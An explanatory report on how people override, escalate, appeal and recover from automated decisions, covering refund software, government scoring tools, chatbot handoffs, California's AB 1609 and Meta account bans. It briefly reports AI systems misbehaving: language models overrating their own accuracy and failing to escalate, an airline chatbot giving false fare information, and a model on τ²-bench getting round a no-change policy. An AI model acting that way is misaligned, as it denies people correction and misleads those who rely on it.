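# Human Override, Escalation and Recovery in Automated Recommendation Systems

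## How an automated recommendation takes effect and how it can be reversed

An automated recommendation is a software output, such as a score, a flag, a predicted date or a proposed action, that a person or another program then acts on. Shops use these outputs to decide on refunds, lenders to assess loan applications, and job centres to sort unemployed people into groups. Sometimes the software also takes an automated action, meaning that it carries out the step itself, such as closing an account, refusing a refund or deleting a file.

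Automated recommendations and actions are wrong at times, and organisations correct the errors in several ways that everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish. In an override, a person with authority sets aside the system's recommendation or action in a particular case. Escalation moves a case from the system, or from junior staff, to someone with more authority or knowledge, who may then change nothing. In an appeal, the affected person asks the organisation to reconsider its decision. Recovery means undoing the effects of an error, and it can fail even after an appeal succeeds, for instance when a platform reinstates an account but has already deleted the photographs in it.

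### One refused refund

Suppose a customer brings a $500 camera back to a store and leaves without a refund. The Retail Equation, a company in Irvine, California, sells retailers software that responds to return requests like hers with a recommendation to approve, warn or deny. According to the company's customer page, *Was your return denied?*, about 1% of recommendations are warnings or denials.

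The store sends the request to the software, which uses a payment card or an identity document to link it to earlier purchases and returns. The software then checks that history for signs of fraud or breaches of the store's policy, weighing factors such as the item's value and how often the customer returns goods. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the general form of such systems. The firm wants to know something it cannot observe (here, whether the customer is cheating), so a model estimates the probability of it from features the firm has recorded. That record can be wrong or incomplete. The customer's son may have made a string of returns on the same card, or a technician at the store may have told her to bring the camera back, which the model has no field for.

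To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which the store refuses. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as an ethical choice, since it fixes how many honest customers the firm will turn away in order to stop dishonest ones. The Retail Equation leaves the threshold to each retailer's "risk tolerance", and a retailer can easily set it without ever estimating how many honest customers it will turn away.

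The recommendation then reaches the cashier, who refuses the refund. The cashier may have no authority to override the recommendation, and the screen may show no reasons that would help the cashier judge it. An online return may not involve a cashier at all.

The customer then gets a slip notifying her of the refusal, with a transaction number and a telephone number. The slip can leave out the reason for the refusal, the data behind it and the name of anyone who can change it. It can also leave out that the retailer may refuse her later returns for a period after one denial.

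If a customer complains about a denied return, The Retail Equation will send her a Retail Activity Report listing the transactions that its software considered. But the company's FAQ says that only the retailer can override a denial or issue a refund, and that the company passes reports of wrong data back to the retailer (The Retail Equation, 2022). The retailer's cashier, however, may not know why the return was denied. The report may not fully explain the denial either. In 2022 the company said that its models used only the customer's history with that retailer and its affiliated brands, but its web page now adds that some retailers ask for insights from other retailers' aggregated data. A list of her own returns could hardly show her how that data affected the decision.

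If a customer's complaint goes to a chatbot, the outcome depends on the handoff, when the bot transfers the case and its history to a human. A firm may have reason to avoid handoffs if it judges its service by the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human. The rate also counts contacts in which the customer gave up with the problem unsolved.

If a person at the retailer takes up the case, their review is meaningful only if they have the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. A reviewer who sees only the score, for example, can do little except confirm it. Courts and legislators have their own tests for meaningful human review.

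The reviewer may grant the refund but leave the wrong entry in the customer's history, in which case her next return will be refused for the same reason. Engineers can sometimes correct the data by rollback, which returns the system to an earlier recorded state. Effects that can't be erased call for a compensating action, a new step that offsets them. For example, if the customer paid a bank charge while waiting for her $500, the store can reimburse her for it. An irreversible action is one whose effect can be neither erased nor adequately offset. Software agents with access to files and payments have made such actions a more pressing concern.

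Remediation means finding everyone harmed by an error and restoring them, as far as possible, to where they would have been without it. If the fault that attached a son's returns to his mother's record also affected 400 other families, her successful appeal won't help them unless the retailer looks for them.

### When the recommendation becomes the decision

The store formally makes the decision, with the software as an adviser. Poland's job centres had a similar arrangement from 2014. A scoring system used 24 data points to sort each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could reject the computer's result, but early statistics that Jedrzej Niklas reports in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. This was mainly because they had no time to consider decisions in detail, but they also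 feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

A low override rate is weak evidence by itself that staff are deferring to a tool, because they would also rarely override a very accurate one. In Poland, other evidence suggests that the tool was not accurate. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that it should change. The Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and capable of discrimination. Experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. But the Polish clerks had reasons to go along with the computer even if they did not trust it, because they lacked the time to disagree and bore the risk of disagreeing personally.

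Small design choices can have the same effect. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases officials should act on. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, drawing on documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of information requests, reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the British data protection regulator on a related information request, includes the Home Office's reply. The department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because an official must still enter it in the main casework system. The regulator accepted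 this account.

The Home Office's account of what officials may do is compatible with Privacy International's account of how much effort it takes them to do it. An official with a backlog can have full authority to reject a recommendation and still find it quicker to accept every time. Figures on how often officials reject recommendations, and how often those rejections prove right, would be more informative about the tool than either account.

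Sometimes staff do not have permission to correct an error themselves. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office replaced a border watch-list system with Helios. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Helios users could not amend records. The owner of the source data had to do it, and staff had no dedicated channel for reporting errors to the owner. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. In the first ten days staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. A wrong entry could lead officers to detain a traveller for extra checks.

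The Home Office later opened a temporary reporting channel. By March 2026, officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The earlier shortage of reports was evidently a poor indicator of the data's quality.

### Contesting a decision and changing one's circumstances

In its question sheet, The Retail Equation also advises customers to return things less often, return cheaper things, and keep within the time limit, so that a future denial is less likely. This may be useful to a customer whom the software rightly flagged, but it doesn't address the problem of the woman with the camera, who did nothing wrong.

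Philosophers and computer scientists call such advice recourse. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish it from contestation: recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestation aims to change one that has already been made. For example, a rejected job applicant seeking recourse learns that one more internship would have secured an interview, and then completes one. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as sound and cooperates with the system, whereas someone contesting a decision starts from the belief that it is wrong, and the organisation may prefer not to find out whether it is.

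Seeking recourse and contesting a decision also require different information. Advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, such as savings or qualifications. The strongest ground for contesting a decision often concerns something the person cannot easily change, for example that the firm would have said yes if she were of another race and all else were equal. An organisation that chooses which explanation to give can therefore offer true and useful advice about recourse while withholding the fact that would have supported a complaint.

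How much must the person show? Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and for contestability they ask only for the first. Freiesleben and colleagues concentrate on the second. They argue that the usual technical explanations of a model's output reveal at most an error somewhere among similar cases, which leaves open whether this decision was wrong. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a firm to reverse itself by its own standards:

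- Wrong data about the person. If the store removes the son's returns from the record and the score drops below the threshold, the refusal has no basis left.
- Overruling evidence that the model never considered, such as the technician's message telling her to return the camera. Here the software may have processed its inputs perfectly.
- Conflicting results from equally good models. Suppose engineers train 100 models by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, and 30 would approve the return. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong, so the chance that the store's chosen model has erred is at least 30%, unless the store has a good reason to prefer it.

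The first two are possible for an ordinary customer if she can see her data and speak to a person. The third is not, because only the firm can train the other models. Both papers therefore propose giving people limited access to the model, so that they can enter different facts and see whether the result changes.

The standard objection to such access, that people will use it to cheat, applies much more to rules and weightings than to a person's own record. When the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained and published the job centres' questions and scoring rules, jobseekers understood the system better and some of them gamed it. The Home Office withheld details of IPIC to prevent this kind of gaming, and the regulator agreed. But letting the camera buyer see that somebody else's returns are in her file gives a fraudster very little useful information.

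### When a case should go to a human

No organisation can have a person examine everything, so it needs a rule for choosing. Let p be the chance that the automated decision is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the review. Without review the expected loss is p × L. With review some errors still slip through, and the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Review is the cheaper course when

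p × d × L > c.

The figures here and in the staffing sum below are illustrative. Let p = 0.05, d = 0.8 and c = $6. If L is the customer's loss of $500, a review is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, which is more than its $6 cost, so it should happen. If the firm counts only its own loss from a wrong refusal, say $50 in lost custom, the same review is worth $2 and does not happen. The break-even loss is $150, so a law or contract that made the firm bear at least that much of the damage would justify the review on financial grounds alone.

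Of the four quantities, p is the hardest to know. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for a reviewer who never misses an error. They then had eight language models of the GPT-5 era predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and either act on each prediction or escalate. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its pattern of escalation. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. In the refund example, a system that puts its error rate at 1% when the true rate is 5% values the review at $4 and does not escalate the case.

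Training can teach a model to calculate when to escalate, but someone still has to supply a reliable estimate of the prediction's accuracy. After practice in writing out the expected cost, one of the models chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers do no harm. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a weaker model that hands work to a stronger one, and its formula includes the chance that the stronger model is right. The same consideration applies to human reviewers. A reviewer who decided each case afresh and was right 80% of the time would make a system that is already right 95% of the time less accurate. Even a careful reviewer who wrongly overturned 1% of sound refusals, at $500 each, would reduce the $20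 benefit by $4.75.

### How many reviewers an appeal system needs

Suppose a large platform takes two million automated actions a day and 0.1% of them are wrong, which is 2,000 errors a day. If all 2,000 people affected appeal, along with 8,000 others whose cases the system decided correctly, the platform receives 10,000 appeals a day. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each appeal handles 40 in an eight-hour shift, so the platform needs 250 reviewers to keep up. With 100 reviewers, it clears 4,000 appeals a day and the backlog grows by 6,000. After 30 days, 180,000 people are waiting, and the team would need another 45 days to clear the backlog even if nobody else appealed.

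Even 250 reviewers would have no spare capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human checking of AI output as a queue, in which waiting times grow without bound once work arrives as fast as the team can process it. The team could then never make up a day lost to illness. The model also predicts that reviewers will check less and accept more of the output as the queue grows, which is rational because each minute spent on one case delays all the others. The errors they miss create more work later. To keep up with 10,000 appeals, 100 reviewers would have to spend under five minutes on each.

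So d falls below 0.8 because hurried reviewers catch fewer errors, and c rises above $6 because each extra case makes everyone else wait. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a queueing study of human review, models the cost of each escalated case as a fixed fee plus a delay cost that rises at an increasing rate as the queue grows.

The great advantage of appeals over random checks is that an appeal is itself evidence of error, so it helps identify the cases worth a person's time. Before anyone complains, the probability p that a decision is wrong is 0.001, and a review is worth 40 cents even counting the customer's $500 loss. One in five people who appeal is right, so for appeals p is 0.2 and the review is worth $80. Counting only the firm's own $50 loss, it is worth $8, still more than the $6 it costs.

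That holds only if the people with good cases appeal. If half of them gave up, the platform would receive 9,000 appeals and need 225 reviewers. Its staffing figures would improve, but 1,000 errors a day would go uncorrected.

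## Customer service chatbots and California's right to a human agent

An appeal can correct a wrong decision only if it reaches someone with the power to review it, and at many large companies a complaint first reaches a chatbot. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites an estimate that 80% of companies were using such bots in 2025 or planning to. The bots answer routine questions cheaply and at any hour, but their design also determines which complaints reach human staff.

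### How a chatbot controls access to staff

Suppose the woman with the refused camera types into the retailer's chat window that she wants her money back. The software first has to work out what she is asking for, a step called intent detection. The simplest bots have the customer choose from a menu. Rule-based bots search her message for keywords. Bots built on large language models interpret the whole sentence and can ask her to clarify if it is unclear.

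The software then acts within the policies and tools the company has given it. A policy is a written instruction, such as a time limit on returns. A tool is a connection to another system that lets the bot do something, such as look up an order or issue a refund of up to $50. Here the bot looks up the return and finds that the store denied it. Like the cashier, it can't pay her if the retailer has given it no tool for overriding a denial, however well it interprets her message.

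A chatbot can hand a customer over to a person, most obviously when she asks for one. A company can weaken this trigger by having the bot respond to the word "agent" with another offer of help. Another common trigger is repeated failure, such as two answers in a row that the customer rejects. If the count restarts with each conversation, a customer who gives up and comes back later has to reject two more answers before she reaches a person. Designers can also set the bot to hand over when its confidence score for an answer is low, which works only if the score is a reliable measure of accuracy. And they can list high-stakes subjects, such as suspected fraud, a death or a medicine, that go to a person regardless of the score.

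The employee who takes over needs to know who the customer is, whether she has proved her identity, what she wants, what the bot looked up and tried, and anything it promised her. The employee should receive the full conversation along with any summary, since a language model's summary can contain mistakes. The case also has to arrive in the right queue, because an employee who can only track parcels can't help with the camera, however complete the file is.

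Some automated systems give customers no way to reach a person. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public comment to New York City from a customer whose pharmacy had called for information it needed to fill a prescription. To call back and leave a message, the customer had to shout at an automated phone system for over four minutes. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dosage, the customer could either go to the pharmacy in person or do without the medicine. The commenter would have settled for voicemail instead of a conversation with a human.

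### What the containment rate leaves out

A company that judges its phone system by containment would count that call as a success if the customer hung up. The measure is attractive because each contained contact saves an employee's time and the company can get the figure directly from its logs. It is harder to find out whether the customer got what she needed.

In an invented example, 10,000 people contact a company in one week. The bot solves 5,000 of their problems, 2,000 people reach an employee and 3,000 give up, so containment is 80% although the bot solved only 50% of the problems. The company then removes the button for reaching an agent, and half of the 2,000 who would have pressed it give up instead. Containment rises to 90% and staff costs fall, but the bot solves no more problems than before. Repeat attempts raise the figure further, because a customer who tries three times before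 giving up adds three contained contacts.

Some software vendors charge per resolution, but whether that is a remedy depends on what they count as a resolution. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin and charged 99 cents per resolution in 2025, counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, another vendor, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Its clients therefore don't pay for work the software failed to complete, but a vendor that earns nothing from handoffs has a reason to want fewer of them.

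Better measures include the number of customers who come back about the same problem within a few days and the number who leave after asking for a person. A company can also check its records to see whether the customer got what they wanted, such as a posted refund or a reopened account.

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work an AI voice bot had taken over from its staff. In July it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing the bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It conceded that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant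 business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The staff answering the phones had a more accurate picture of the workload than the managers cutting their jobs, but the bank published no data showing whether the bot had failed callers or demand had grown for other reasons.

### Testing whether support agents hand over when they should

The best-known tests of support agents only come close to measuring this. *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells such agents, had one language model play a customer while another acted for a shop or an airline. The agent had a written policy and tools, including one that transferred the customer to a human, which it was supposed to use only if the request was outside what it could do. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved fewer than half of the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks on average. When the researchers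 ran each retail task eight times, GPT-4o succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

Models have improved greatly since. By the end of 2025, the best models were solving about 98% of the telephone-company tasks in *τ²-bench*, a successor released that year. But those scores don't establish that the models hand customers over to humans well. The original test mainly compared the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. Neither a transfer to a human nor a refusal changes the database, so an agent that refused a customer it should have transferred could get full marks.

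The successor's airline tasks had a different problem. In one, the agent was supposed to refuse to change a cheap ticket because the policy barred changes to that class. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4.5 model instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy permitted, and then changed the flight. This counted as a failure on the benchmark, although the customer would probably have been pleased and the airline might have had mixed feelings. For this kind of request, a capable bot with adequate tools can do as much as a human agent, which matters when legislators decide whether customers need access to a human to get their problems solved.

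A more informative test would plant cases that the agent cannot properly resolve, record whether it transfers them, and check what the employee receives. It would also include errors that neither the agent nor the customer has noticed, since those are the hardest for any handoff rule to catch.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt encountered such an error in November 2022, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website after the death of a grandmother. According to the site's chatbot, a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The same answer linked to a page that contradicted it, stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

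None of the usual triggers would have sent this conversation to a person, because Moffatt had not asked for one, nothing had visibly failed, and the chatbot's answer sounded certain. The conversation would have counted as "contained", meaning handled without staff. Only a rule sending all bereavement questions to staff would have escalated it.

Moffatt later reached human staff. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative, looking at a screenshot of the chat, admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

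Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on one of them. Air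 Canada had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is ordinary negligence law and would be hard for a company elsewhere to dismiss. It makes a company responsible for what its bot tells customers but doesn't require the company to let them reach a human agent. A customer who gets no answer at all has no false statement to sue over. Suing is also impractical for most people, given that Moffatt spent about 15 months recovering the price of a plane ticket.

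### Who is covered by California's AB 1609

In January 2026, the office of California Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur announced AB 1609, a bill guaranteeing "the right to speak with a real human" for customer service. An early version gave companies five minutes to provide one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a considerably softer version on 28 September, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

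*AB 1609* (2026), a page in the legislative database of the news organisation CalMatters, reproduces the law's final text. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. An April draft applied only to those that offered a chatbot. The final version dropped this condition, so it also covers businesses that have an automated phone menu but no chatbot.

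A customer is a person living in California, judged by the address on their account. The law covers only services that customers pay for, and its definition excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a chance to pay later. It therefore seems not to help somebody who is locked out of a free Facebook account and has to deal with Meta's support assistant. It is less clear whether the law covers paying customers of a service that also has a free version.

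The bill exempts hospitals for communications about care, appointments, billing, insurance and prior authorisation. It also exempts business-to-business lines and consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit files. Telephone and water services are exempt if they already comply with the state utility regulator's service rules. Zbur's statement in support of the bill had named utilities and health care among the areas where failing to reach a person can have serious consequences. Health insurers, however, are not on the list of exemptions.

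### What companies must do from January 2027

A covered business may not represent a chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would likely think the chatbot is human, the business must clearly disclose that it isn't, in the medium the customer is using.

During its regular business hours, the company must also give customers a simple way to ask for an agent on every channel where it provides customer service. Those hours must include ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week, which is 50 or 56 of the week's 168 hours. Outside business hours, the company can leave customer service entirely to a bot. In June the bill still required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" feature, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The final text requires only a simple one, and a company complies if customers can reach an agent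 with commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests. A chat window that responds to the word "agent" would probably comply, even without a button showing customers that option.

Once the customer has asked, the company must make a good-faith effort either to connect her to an agent within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day for an agent to call or connect with her. Pharmacies have a third option, which is to call back within one business hour.

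The April draft let the customer choose between a connection and an appointment, entitled her to an estimate of the waiting time, and let her choose between text, email and phone. The final law contains none of these provisions. A company could apparently meet a request on Friday afternoon with an appointment on Monday, even if the customer has a flight on Saturday.

After the connection, the company must make a good-faith effort to keep each wait to 15 minutes or less and the total wait, including time in "escalation queues", to an hour or less. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A company that offers phone support must post the number on its website, but one with no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to add one if customers can promptly reach an agent some other way.

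A company meets the "good faith" requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. A 40-minute wait is therefore not necessarily a violation, and a prosecutor would have to examine the company's staffing and systems to find out. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, technical outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control.

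Only a public prosecutor can enforce it, with a penalty of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The customer cannot sue under it, but she keeps her rights under other laws and could still sue over the refund. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The penalty would deter such a company only if prosecutors could count each affected customer as a separate violation, and the text doesn't define a violation. According to a Senate analysis on the same CalMatters page, an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500, slightly more than the maximum penalty for a repeat violation.

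### Whether the person who answers can fix the problem

The law does not require the human agent to be able to solve the customer's problem. It defines an agent as any human being who provides direct customer service or support for the business as an employee, contractor or representative. The definition sets no requirements for the agent's authority, training, access to records or power to override the software. Companies also do not have to pass the customer's conversation with the chatbot on to the agent.

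If the camera retailer is big enough to be covered by AB 1609, the customer should reach an agent within 15 minutes or get an appointment. The retailer has complied even if the agent then tells her that the system has denied the return and that he can't change it. Air Canada's representative would also have satisfied a law of this kind by acknowledging the misleading answer, even though the airline kept the money.

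A prosecutor might argue that someone who can only read out what is on the screen isn't providing "service" or "support". That argument would be hard to win, because the legislature could easily have required that the person have authority to act and did not, even though Zbur referred in a statement to a human who could "help solve the problem". The reference to escalation queues suggests that legislators expected some cases to go to more senior staff. The provision limits how long a customer waits in such a queue but doesn't require the company to staff it.

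California's law on food delivery apps, which Newsom signed in October 2025, comes a little closer. According to Restaurant Dive, platforms may use automated support but must let the customer promptly connect with a human representative if automation can't address the issue. Because this right applies when automation has failed to solve a problem, it is more natural to expect the human to solve it.

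Access to a human agent has some value even if the agent can't overturn the chatbot's decision. The agent can notice that the returns on a customer's file belong to someone else and report it, or tell the customer whom to write to. Some agents will already have discretion over refunds. But a company that wants to keep its chatbot's decisions in place can comply with AB 1609 by hiring agents who have no authority to change them.

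### Arguments over the time limits

The bill's sponsor was District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in keeping customer service jobs. The union wrote that chatbots trap customers in loops of scripted answers and can put their health or employment at risk when something important goes wrong. It also warned that the technology would displace workers who do things an automated tool cannot fully understand. The law does more to help customers than to protect these workers' jobs, because it sets no minimum number of staff and counts a contractor in another country as an agent.

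Legislators had plenty of evidence that customers dislike chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". The Assembly committee cites a white paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human, 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem, and 35% said chatbots solved problems effectively. The surveys measured general attitudes and predate the best current models. They didn't measure how often people ask for a human and fail to get one, which is the problem the law addresses.

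The Senate committee quotes Ori Faran, an executive whose company surveyed 594 consumers about waiting. It found that 81% would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant at once. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or longer. If people behave as they say they would, a company that keeps callers waiting for 14 minutes would lose most of them while staying within the law's 15-minute limit.

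Industry groups objected that time limits push agents to hurry, which causes mistakes and weakens security checks. The concern is reasonable, but the law limits how long customers wait, not how long agents may spend with them, so a company can comply by hiring more people or scheduling calls. If it does neither, its agents will be under pressure to hurry.

InternetWorks, a trade group, argued that one set of rules would not suit free apps, paid subscriptions and online marketplaces, and that companies might abandon useful AI tools to avoid the cost of human support. The California Chamber of Commerce said that phone calls are often worse than a secure website for verifying someone's identity. Later amendments addressed much of this criticism. The final law excludes free services, doesn't force companies to open phone lines, and applies whether or not a company has a chatbot, so a company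 can't avoid the law by dropping its chatbot.

The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, argued that the five-minute limit in one version of the bill ignored routine swings in demand. A call centre with ten agents who each spend six minutes on a call can handle 100 calls an hour. If 200 people call in an hour, 100 will still be waiting when it ends, and the last of them will wait about an hour more. To avoid this, the company would need twice the staff for a peak that might come once a week. The appointment option now answers most of that objection, because the company can book the other 100 callers for the next morning.

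Reason's point about evidence is stronger. The bill did not require companies to log or report how long customers waited, so the attorney general would have to build a case from complaints. The final law does not require logging either, and legislators removed an earlier requirement that companies maintain a process for complaints about not reaching a person. Prosecutors could demand records in an investigation but would need a reason to open one.

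Reason preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a human or by software. This makes sense for routine requests, and it would reward a company for enabling its bot to pay refunds. The difficulty is deciding who judges whether a problem is solved. In the camera case, the retailer considers the matter closed and the customer does not. Without some outside check, the company would judge its own work, much as it did under Intercom's definition when customers walked away.

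### Rules in Spain and New York City

Spain has gone further towards requiring an outcome with Law 10/2025, on customer service. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, four days before California's law takes effect. It covers large companies, broadly those with at least 250 workers or more than €50 million in turnover, and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. Companies may not rely on automated answering alone. When callers ask for a person, companies must answer 95% of those calls within three minutes.

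An inspector can verify a percentage across all calls more easily than good faith in a particular call, provided the company keeps honest records. Spain also sets a deadline for dealing with the complaint, generally 15 working days, or five if the customer disputes a wrongful charge. The company can still reject the complaint, and the call handler may still lack the power to change anything, but someone at the company must decide by the deadline, which AB 1609 does not require.

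New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published its proposed rules on 20 October 2026, and the comment period runs into December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that businesses would have to disclose their automated systems and let customers talk to a person. The systems would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions. California's law sets no such standard for automated systems. The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie notes in *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* that the disclosure rule would also cover ordinary phone menus.

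The proposal also addresses the lack of evidence that Reason found in California. A business with no specified route to human help would be presumed to be engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable practice unless it could rebut the presumption. According to Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, companies would have to count the interactions they classed as resolved without a transfer, and those involving customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. If a company claimed 90% containment while half its callers were on their third attempt, its own records would show the repeat calls. The logs would also distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only entered a queue, but would not record whether that person then corrected the charge or made the promised call.

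On 6 October, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced separate legislation, the POWER Act, that would let New York residents sue companies over unfair business practices, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act* (2026). If the act passes and covers customer service, a New Yorker stuck in a loop could sue the company without waiting for the city to act.

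## Account bans at Meta and outside appeals in Europe

California's law exempts free services, so it seems unlikely to help people who lose a Facebook or Instagram account. Meta, which owns both, disables billions of accounts a year, according to Michael McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions. Most of the disabled accounts are presumably fake. But if Meta disabled two billion accounts in a year and was wrong about only one in 10,000, it would still shut out 200,000 people.

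### Strikes and immediate bans

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision about a whole account, describes how Meta decides whom to ban. When a post breaks a rule, Meta removes it, tells the user and may add a strike to the account. It usually doesn't add one for posts more than 90 days old, or more than four years old if the violation is more severe. A first strike normally brings only a warning, and every strike expires after a year.

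As strikes build up, a Facebook user loses features and then faces longer and longer suspensions. Instagram has no suspensions. Instead, Meta mainly stops the user from broadcasting live for a time, which doesn't affect the many people who never do so. If the strikes continue, Meta disables the account permanently. Standard and severe strikes have separate thresholds for a ban. One of Meta's public pages says that a 30-day restriction on creating content can follow five strikes and another says ten, so users would struggle to work out where they stand.

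Meta can also ban an account for a single post it considers egregious. Its standard example is child sexual exploitation, but the same rule covers threats that pose a genuine risk of physical harm and some activity involving dangerous drugs or human exploitation. Meta told the Board that it assesses these cases individually, looking at factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", so that it can act quickly against dangerous accounts.

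A user banned immediately by mistake loses the whole account without any earlier warning, whereas a user given a mistaken strike loses one post and the strike expires within a year.

### The 2025 ban waves

In the summer of 2025, people in several countries reported that Meta had disabled their accounts, often without a clear reason. Many said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons*, and some feared the police would get involved. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied a widespread problem, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

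SmarterArticles' blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts the case of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician. In June 2025 she posted a video of herself with her daughter, and Meta disabled the Instagram business account she had spent nine years building. Meta rejected the appeal she filed minutes later. It restored the account and apologised after ABC News contacted the company. Archer said a human reviewer would have seen that she wasn't exploiting children.

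Human reviewers don't always catch a mistaken ban. In one case, which Slashdot quotes from BBC reporting, a moderator apparently double-checked a man's ban in June 2025 and confirmed that he had broken a rule. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, he lost the account again, along with his Facebook account. Meta restored the Facebook account two days later, but not the Instagram one. Restoring the Instagram account in July evidently hadn't removed whatever triggered the original ban.

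### Meta's figures on its own mistakes

SmarterArticles collects several statements Meta has made about its error rate. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024. He thought one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. In May Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It has since said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, although a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

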